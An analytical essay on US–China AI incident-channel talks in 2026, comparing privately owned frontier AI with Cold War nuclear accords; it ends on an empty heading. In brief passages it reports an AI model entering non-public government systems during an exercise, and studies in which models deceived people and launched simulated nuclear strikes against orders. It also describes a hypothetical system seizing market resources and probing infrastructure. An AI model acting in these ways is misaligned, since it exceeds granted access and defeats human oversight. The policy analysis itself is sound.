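# Private AI Developers and US–China Risk-Reduction Agreements: The Contrast with State-Controlled Nuclear Arsenals

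## Cold War risk-reduction accords and the current US–China talks

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have talked on and off about its dangers since 2023. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a regular dialogue on these dangers and to set up an incident channel through which each government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

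Before the US–China agreement, Ruhl (2024) proposed in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Washington and Beijing copy two US–Soviet agreements, the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Part of the appeal was that the two governments could do this without first settling disputes such as the one over American export controls on advanced chips.

Both of Ruhl's models are risk-reduction accords, which aim to prevent accidents, misreadings and escalation, for example through notification or consultation, without cutting anyone's weapons. Arms limitation agreements go further and cap, cut or ban weapons or capabilities. American and Soviet officials signed one of each in Moscow on successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 required warships to keep clear of one another but did not reduce either fleet. The SALT I agreement of 26 May barred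 both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The US–China arrangement of September 2026 is a risk-reduction accord because its published wording does not cap the power or number of either side's AI models.

### What the Cold War accords required

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline because diplomatic messages had travelled too slowly to keep up with events during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As Ruhl recounts, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing messages to a telegraph runner and praying that he would go straight to the Western Union office. The memorandum of June 1963 required each government to run a terminal in its own capital, keep the link working around the clock and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Military staff at the Pentagon operated the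 American terminal.

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of the nuclear weapons "under its control". Each also agreed to warn the other immediately of any accident that might lead to a detonation and a risk of war, and to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its territory in the other's direction. The armed forces that held the weapons also guarded them and reported incidents and launches, and the governments were to use the hotline for urgent warnings.

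The US Secretary of the Navy and the commander of the Soviet fleet signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and their navies carried it out. Captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations, and crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to cover merchant and fishing ships, but the duty still fell on naval crews.

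The last of the four, the 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created an office in each capital for sending formal notices. The State Department housed the American centre, and the Ministry of Defence housed the Soviet one. The centres at first transmitted the notices of missile launches that the agreements of 1971 and 1972 already required, while the leaders kept the hotline for crises.

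Each government carried out all four agreements by giving orders to its own forces and offices. American companies built many of the missiles and ships, but the agreements placed no duties on any company, and no company had to supply the information that the other side received. All four agreements entered into force on the day they were signed, which was possible because the signatories already had authority over the people who had to change their conduct.

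The benefit of the accords is hard to establish. Leaders used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without the line. The US–China record is also mixed. The two governments have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. American officers reportedly used the military link in 2020 to assure worried Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming, but China ignored the crisis lines during the spy balloon incident of 2023. A government can refuse to answer even when it owns everything it has to report on, so some of the difficulties of the incident channel have nothing to do with AI or companies.

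### Frontier developers and model weights

The systems under discussion in the current talks come from frontier developers, companies or institutes that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, said in May 2026 that the government was consulting the three American companies and called them "very good partners", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In 1971, by contrast, the US government itself controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles through the Strategic Air Command, a part of the air force.

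An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a long and expensive computation adjusts the weights until the program performs well on its training data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further to change what it does.

Many developers keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on servers they control and sell access over the internet. They can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Others release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot call back the copies. The four Cold War accords have no counterpart to this, because neither superpower gave its warheads to the public. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*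 lists open-source models among the issues the two governments still have to address, along with Chinese access to American models and how the talks relate to chip export controls.

### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to 2026

The talks go back to November 2023, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in San Francisco and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Fudan University chronology. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University says they discussed AI risks and global governance, while Brookings says the meeting was about military applications. Brookings calls it a mismatch because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials.

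In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, which looks ahead to the new dialogue, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It resembles the Cold War accords because no company launches nuclear weapons, so each president could make the promise about forces under his own command.

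The Geneva channel lapsed after the administration changed in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society. Talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent presented the plan in more competitive terms. He doubted that the two sides would be talking if China were ahead, The Daily Signal reported, and spoke of writing American practices and values into the guardrails and then rolling them out to the world.

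In July, press reports said the first session would take place in September, before Xi's state visit to the United States. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and that economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

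### The texts of September 2026

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on the last evening, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each account. The two passages closely match, with a few differences in wording.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
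|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | agreed, for "SI incidents" | agreed, for "AI incidents" |

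Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which makes sense if they counted the New York session as the first. The difference between "by" and "in" is small, although the American "by" would have allowed a meeting in October.

The difference between "SI" and "AI" could matter more. Berkowitz reported a White House statement that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's short notice, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the term. The difference may be only one of labels, since the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. But in ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing warning could argue that a fault in a lesser system was not an "SI incident". A shared definition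 could close that gap, but the two governments have not published one.

Neither passage mentions companies. The parties are two governments, and the channel is "bilateral". The wording does not specify whether an incident at a private developer counts or how the developer's government would learn of it.

The same summit also produced a more traditional commitment. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum would govern two armed forces, as the 1972 agreement governed two navies, whereas the AI channel grew out of trade talks and concerns a technology built and used mostly by civilians.

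### November: the New York speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Officials disclosed little in the following weeks. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

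Most of the public detail about American aims comes from a speech Bessent gave to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes it at some length. Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

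The speech went beyond the Cold War pattern on pre-release testing. The 1971 agreement required each government to look after its own warheads. Frontier developers build the models that Bessent wants tested and decide when to release them, so an exchange of best practices between treasuries or ministries has an effect only if the methods reach the developers. China's public summary of the agenda did not list testing or human authority as topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

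Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour and came amid friction over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026); three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. At APEC, Trump declared American opposition to global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to the same readout, Trump asked for more cooperation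 on "super intelligence". The Chinese state news agency was thus still using different words for the two leaders' remarks two months after the supposed agreement on terms.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for the technology, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump can consistently reject international rules on AI and still want a warning line between the two governments, because the line would not restrain any developer. Whether "guardrails" would restrain anyone depends on how they are defined, and neither leader has given a definition.

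On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both sides hold to it, this pledge would extend the Lima understanding well past nuclear weapons. How far is unclear, because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" military actions at another. Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but no such pledge, so the pledge rests for now on an American official's description of a private conversation. Like the Lima understanding, it concerns the conduct of armed forces, which each president can command.

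### What the public knows about the dialogue and the channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, the two governments had still not announced a date. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had referred to a "Shenzhen dialogue", and Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the new forum, so the two governments may count the Trump–Xi conversation as the promised exchange. But Xinhua's readout and Bessent's remarks to CNBC cover the presidents' conversation, and neither mentions a separate session of officials, though a quiet meeting remains possible. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

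In his November speech Bessent still spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and no public statement shows that it is in operation. EconoTimes surveyed the public material and found that the governments have not disclosed who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would require a warning, or how the side receiving one should respond. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cites, thinks the last two gaps are dangerous because, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The negotiators of 1971 had an easier job here because they could name the event they feared, a possible nuclear detonation, and both militaries knew what one looked like. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information,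 but warns that distrust between the governments could slow even that.

Some of this vagueness is normal two months after a summit, and secrecy about staffing may be deliberate. But a threshold has to fit the events likely to happen, and the best-known AI incidents of 2026 did not begin in an army or a ministry. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients.

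Ruhl had imagined cases of both kinds two years earlier. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military calls its Chinese counterpart to explain that the drone's behavior is unintended. That call would have made sense to the officers who carried out the 1972 agreement. In the other, a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a powerful system that begins to gather resources on the stock markets and probe critical infrastructure. China wants to call Washington and may have only minutes to do so. Neither government owns that system or employs the people who can switch it off.

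Ruhl also wanted the two governments to notify each other of major training runs, much as Cold War governments did with missile launches. On the US side, he relied on a 2023 executive order that required companies to report such runs to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Pentagon needed no such rule for missile launches because it carried them out itself. This difference raises the question of how private ownership affects agreements to report or restrain AI development.

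## Ownership, control and knowledge of the technology

The case against reusing the Cold War accords for AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Cold War accords worked because each government that signed them controlled the weapons in question.
2. Neither the American nor the Chinese government controls frontier AI in that way.
3. So the Cold War template fails for AI, or the two governments have to change it.

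The word "controlled" covers three things here. A government may own a technology, meaning that it holds the legal title. It may have state control, meaning that it has the power to decide what people do with the technology. And it may know what the technology can do and what is happening to it. A government can have one of these without the others, just as a landlord owns a flat but does not decide who visits and may not know that the boiler has failed. During the Cold War each superpower seemed to have all three with its nuclear weapons, so negotiators had little reason to ask which of them an agreement relied on.

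### How Kissinger, Allison and Sullivan put the difference

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I for President Nixon, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis, name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. First, governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were by 2023 far ahead of any comparable government effort in AI. Because these companies compete with one another, Kissinger and Allison expect national interests to be "underweighted" when the companies weigh risks against rewards. Second, AI is digital, so it is harder to count and observe than missiles. Third, it spreads too fast for negotiations that last decades.

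They mostly criticize companies' motives, which a government can correct with rules, without taking the companies over. They want a national commission to draft mandatory safeguards, including a duty to stress-test new models for extreme risks before release. They did not think diplomacy had to wait for these safeguards, and they urged Biden and Xi to meet in November 2023 and tell each other, among other things, how each country kept its companies from "exporting risks". To explain that, a leader has to know what the companies are doing.

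Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote after the first round of US–China talks had lapsed. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, lists five differences:

- Governments can count missiles and warheads, but they cannot easily count algorithms or establish everything an algorithm can do.
- The same AI model can serve research and warfare, whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear.
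- AI also brings dangers from terrorists and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their creators did not intend. Arms control dealt chiefly with states threatening other states.
- At least in the United States, many competing companies drive the development of AI, so more people have to take part in the discussions.
- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, whereas nuclear negotiators basically knew what they were dealing with.

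Only one of Sullivan's five points concerns companies, and from it he draws the mild conclusion that governments must involve a wider range of actors. He values unofficial talks among academics and business leaders but thinks they cannot replace direct contact between governments. The difficulty of verification and the dispute over future capabilities are problems of knowledge, and would remain even if each government took over all its developers.

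Sullivan also recalls that the Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though each president already commanded his country's nuclear forces and hardly any reasonable person would oppose the promise. Slow diplomacy on AI is therefore weak evidence that private developers are the obstacle.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, are more sceptical. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they repeat Kissinger and Allison's three differences between AI and nuclear weapons and suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, since countries are still working out what they want from AI in their security policy. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which work much like risk-reduction accords. Even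 the writers who most stress the difference between AI and nuclear weapons would therefore keep part of the Cold War approach, and the remaining question is which part depends on who owns the technology.

### Private companies in the American nuclear programme

Private companies built and ran much of the American nuclear weapons complex. According to the historian of science Johnston, the chemical company DuPont was responsible for the first plutonium-production reactors, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, from 1942 to 1946, and for the next generation, at Savannah River, from 1950 to 1989. General Electric later made plutonium at Hanford, Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and Dow Chemical shaped plutonium and uranium into weapon parts near Denver.

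The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it title to all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Anyone who held such material lost title to it and received compensation. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate the plants under contract, but they had to report to the Commission, admit its inspectors frequently, follow its security rules and get its permission before subcontracting. Nobody could make an atomic weapon without authorisation, and the Commission itself needed the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

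The same Act classed all data on making atomic weapons as "restricted data", regardless of who held it. Before a contractor's employee could see such data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate the employee's character, associations and loyalty. Anyone who passed the data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The government thus let company engineers learn how to make bombs but controlled what they could do with that knowledge.

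Even so, the government did not always know how many usable bombs it had. In 1946 and 1947, when the United States owned every atomic bomb in the world, officials visited the weapons laboratories, and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, later called what they found a shock. The stock of ready bombs that he and the top military leaders had assumed was there "did not exist", as Furman (1988) recounts in *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history of the Sandia weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

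Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners concluded that they needed factory management, and they wanted the telephone company AT&T to take over Sandia. The University of California, which then managed the laboratory, was asking to leave because its regents thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime. In May 1949 President Truman wrote to the heads of AT&T and its research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, and asked them to manage Sandia as a service to the nation.

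AT&T negotiated its terms while the Justice Department was suing to break it up. The suit had been filed in January, and AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that it would destroy the combination of research and manufacturing that the government now wanted to hire. He sought assurances that the contract would not count against AT&T in court. He also insisted on taking no fee or profit, partly to avoid the charge of making money from weapons. A general at the Commission would have preferred to pay a fee so that the government could make AT&T pay for its blunders, but AT&T's negotiators refused. They obtained wide freedom to run the laboratory by "good industrial practice", and the government agreed to cover damage to third parties even where the contractor had been negligent.

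The government nevertheless kept the ownership and control that mattered for an agreement with Moscow. It owned the site, buildings and equipment, set the security rules, and could demand every drawing and memorandum. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, to run the laboratory. The subsidiary had $1,000 of its own, invested in savings bonds. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* describes an arrangement in which the government chooses the missions and the private partner carries them out. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen laboratories are still run this way.

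These contracts are evidence that a government can make promises about a technology that its own staff did not build. They are an imperfect precedent for AI, though, because Western Electric ran Sandia for a single client, which paid all the costs, and could not have offered the bombs to anyone else.

The nuclear power industry wanted to own its fuel, and in August 1964 Lyndon Johnson signed a law that allowed this, ending the government's monopoly on ownership. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" but that government control would continue. The final sections of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) did not reduce the Commission's power to regulate the material and the plants. By mid-1973, private ownership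 of fuel for power reactors had become compulsory.

Three of the four risk-reduction accords, those of 1971, 1972 and 1987, came after the government gave up title to bomb-grade material in 1964. The 1964 change shows that the government could still control the material after giving up ownership. It does not prove that the accords would have survived private ownership of warheads, because the weapons themselves stayed in government hands throughout.

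### The Soviet ministries and what Soviet diplomats knew

The Soviet Union had no such division between owner and operator. A directorate attached to the Council of People's Commissars (later the Council of Ministers) organised the development, production and testing of nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1953, and the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building then did this work until 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)*. The research report *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* credits the state-owned, centrally planned economy with allowing Soviet leaders to concentrate people, materials and money on the project. The Soviet Union had a bomb by August 1949, four years after the United States.

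State ownership did not spread knowledge through the Soviet government. In a discussion transcript at the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, a Russian participant recalls that no Soviet diplomats, not even top ambassadors, knew their country's military doctrine. This is one person's memory, and knowing doctrine is different from knowing the technical state of a warhead. But foreign governments turn to embassies for explanations, and if the participant is right, Soviet ambassadors could not have explained why Soviet forces acted as they did.

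American contractors and Soviet ministries worked under very different forms of ownership, but the two governments accepted identical duties in 1963, 1971 and 1972.

### What the accords drew on

The hotline required little more than a working line, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement depended on captains obeying their admirals. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required authority over the people who handled the weapons and prompt knowledge of any accident. The US Air Force would have had the same duties under the 1971 agreement if it had leased its missiles from the manufacturers.

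Arms limitation required much more knowledge, and the two sides had to share it, because a ceiling on launchers has little meaning until both agree on how many exist. The negotiators of the 1979 SALT II treaty drew up a table of agreed numbers, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. As of November 1978, the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 656 launchers for submarine-based missiles and 574 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 1,398, 950 and 156, respectively.

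The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, went further by extending inspections to a private company. Each side could post inspectors around the clock at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet Union chose a plant at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. It became the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

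Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The company and a new government body, the On-Site Inspection Agency, put a two-mile fence around the site. Soviet inspectors could patrol the fence, watch every vehicle that left, and examine any carrying cargo larger than the first stage of a Pershing II. This right was "extraordinary" at a private industrial plant, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The American general in charge praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start".

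Private employees also worked as inspectors. A subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft was to supply up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors at the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, under a $1.8 million contract. The Soviet side had no private companies involved. Its delegation to Utah in February 1988, which came to plan the inspections, included the general director of the Votkinsk works. The published history lists no Hercules executive among the Americans at the meeting. Those it lists came from the State Department and the inspection agency, which had to deal with Hercules separately.

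Magna is the closest nuclear precedent for placing a frontier AI developer under an international agreement, and the arrangement worked with a private owner. It was easier than an AI equivalent would be for two reasons. Hercules was a defence contractor that had already stopped making the motors in question. Rocket motors also had to be trucked out through the plant's gate, whereas a model's weights can be sent over a network.

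The claim about the Cold War should therefore be that the accords worked, as far as they did, because each government could give orders to the people who handled its weapons and could find out what had happened to the weapons. Governments usually secured this control and knowledge through ownership. But ownership did not guarantee knowledge, as Lilienthal discovered, and after 1964 the American government could control and keep track of reactor fuel without owning it.

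### Frontier AI in 2026

The claim that governments do not control frontier AI is plainly right about ownership in the United States. American developers own their models and pay for them with money from investors and customers, so the government lacks the leverage it had over Sandia, which drew its funds from a government bank account. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), describes "a powerful private sector over which the government has only limited influence". He is discussing the protection of AI facilities against foreign attack, which costs money and slows work, and he expects companies to resist it unless they are persuaded it is necessary.

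Mueller adds that companies influence what the world believes about advanced AI more than the government does, and that they have good reason to emphasize its power because this attracts investment. Private funding can therefore add to the misunderstandings that a US–China agreement is meant to prevent. For example, a Chinese analyst could easily mistake a pitch to investors for a warning of an American military breakthrough.

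State control is more mixed. An American developer normally decides for itself when to train a model, how to test it and when to release it. Seven companies voluntarily pledged at the White House in July 2023 to develop AI safely, and a later federal order requiring developers to report large training runs lasted little more than a year. But Washington decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China, and an army decides how to use a model it installs in a command system. Fujimoto and Benz expect such installations to become common because defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. The presidents therefore have much the same control over military uses as their Cold War predecessors had.

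The Chinese government may have more control over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. Kissinger and Allison called Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba China's "national champions", which suggests closeness to the state, and Sullivan limited his remark about private developers to the American side. If Beijing does have more control, it can promise more than Washington can. It may also suspect bad faith when Washington says that it cannot make a company comply.

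Knowledge of the technology is scarcer than ownership or control, and even the developers do not have enough of it. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons its warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

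Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a model by using it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models play national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most turned to violence or nuclear weapons in rare cases. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that some deceived people without instruction or launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. The researchers needed only the access that any user has, not ownership of the models or authority over their developers. However, all these models are now old, and the conflicts were simulated.

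Outside testers cannot sign up as customers to examine a model that its developer keeps to itself. They could not have foreseen the Australian incident of June 2026 this way, because OpenAI was using the model in an internal exercise. Unless an intelligence agency or the victim notices something, a government learns of such a model only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

Government testers invited in by a company see more than its customers do. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had placed one of its Claude models in a top-secret computing environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads, could evaluate its risks. Neither side could easily have done this alone, because the company had the model, while the agency's staff had the clearances and knew which answers about nuclear weapons would be dangerous. But the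 agency cannot learn from testing one model what else the company is training, or what its employees have found in unreleased models.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, are more hopeful. They expect private companies to keep announcing their breakthroughs because they benefit from publicity, whereas a state programme could classify everything. Their view has some support, since foreign governments learned far more about commercial AI from product launches than they did about warheads from the Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine-Building. But companies have much less reason to disclose that a model has broken into someone else's computers than to advertise what it can do, and the incident channel is meant for accidents of that kind.

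### Matching promises to what governments have

The table sets out what a government must have before it can keep different kinds of promise. The later rows generally demand more.

| Promise | What the government needs | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| To answer messages promptly | Staff and a working line | Hotline, 1963 |
| To keep humans in charge of its weapons | Command of its own forces | Lima understanding, 2024 |
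| To warn of a serious accident | Prompt knowledge of the accident | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 |
| To announce major activities in advance | Knowledge of plans | Missile launch notices, 1971 |
| To test, delay or cap a technology | Control over whoever builds it, and enough shared knowledge to check | SALT II, 1979; INF Treaty, 1987 |
| To hand a technology over to someone else | Ownership, or the power to take it | Baruch Plan, 1946 |

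The September 2026 incident channel is the same kind of commitment as the accident warnings. Washington can promise to pass on what it knows without owning or directing any developer, but it can't promise to know in time unless it can at least require developers to report, which is a limited form of control. In 1946 Congress left uranium ore in private hands but let the Atomic Energy Commission demand reports on who owned, refined and shipped it. A developer's report would still take longer than a military one, because a company's engineers must first recognise that an incident is serious and then decide to tell an official.

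The pre-release testing Bessent hopes for would require much more. Two governments can exchange testing methods freely, but a promise that every frontier model will pass a test means little unless each government can delay a release against the developer's wishes. A cap on capabilities would require both that power and inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would expose both commercial and military secrets. They attribute this problem to AI's mix of civilian and military uses, so nationalising the developers would not solve it. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably distinct from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. They expect companies to join because members could charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets.

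A government needs to own a technology only when it promises to give it away. Kissinger and Allison recount that in 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that the United States transfer its atomic weapons to an international authority, which would then be the only body allowed to have them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Congress had left room for such an arrangement by providing that any part of the Atomic Energy Act that conflicted with a later treaty would lose its force. The United States could make the offer because it owned the bombs. To make a similar offer for AI, it would first have to buy or seize the models from their developers. Even that would not remove the copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

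## Civilian use and spread through markets

The developers would also keep their customers if they were nationalised. A ministry that sold an AI model over the internet would attract much the same users as a company does, at home and abroad, and some of them would misuse it. The US government already does something similar with the Global Positioning System (GPS). It owns the satellites and provides the signal free to anyone with a receiver, including farmers, taxi drivers and hostile armies. Sandia, by contrast, had a private manager and a single customer. Private ownership affects who gives orders to the engineers, but civilian use would complicate a US–China accord even if both governments owned every model, because it affects how many people get the technology and what they do with it.

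AI is unusually dual-use, meaning that it can serve both civilian and military or harmful ends. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and note that it comes mostly from civilian engineers. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

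Lamberth and Scharre think that banning all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century agreement to keep industry out of war. But governments of that period did restrict particular industrial weapons, such as poison gas and submarines. Some of those limits failed, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to how the weapons worked in battle, not to the civilian uses of chemistry and engines. Dual use therefore does not rule out an agreement, as long as negotiators can separate what is banned from what is allowed.

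### Where the nuclear line runs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. International convention classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or above. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level by taking a sample.

Inspectors also check quantities, using a method called material accounting. Most countries have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Plant operators record how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and stays on site, and their government reports the totals to the agency. IAEA inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and review camera footage. They look for a shortfall large enough to matter, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms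 of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method is the same whether a ministry or a company owns the plant.

Klyman and Piliero overstate the case a little when they describe enrichment to bomb grade and the reprocessing of spent fuel as steps with no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also go on to make bomb material. Peaceful and military uses can still be distinguished reasonably well, because inspectors can measure the material's weight and composition.

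Klyman and Piliero write that AI has no "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, using the same weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and reserve some functions for approved customers, but someone can change these settings. Inspections face the same problem. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if only software separates a permitted weapon from a banned one, the weapon's owner can install an update after the inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building an enrichment plant.

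### Claude in the Maven targeting system

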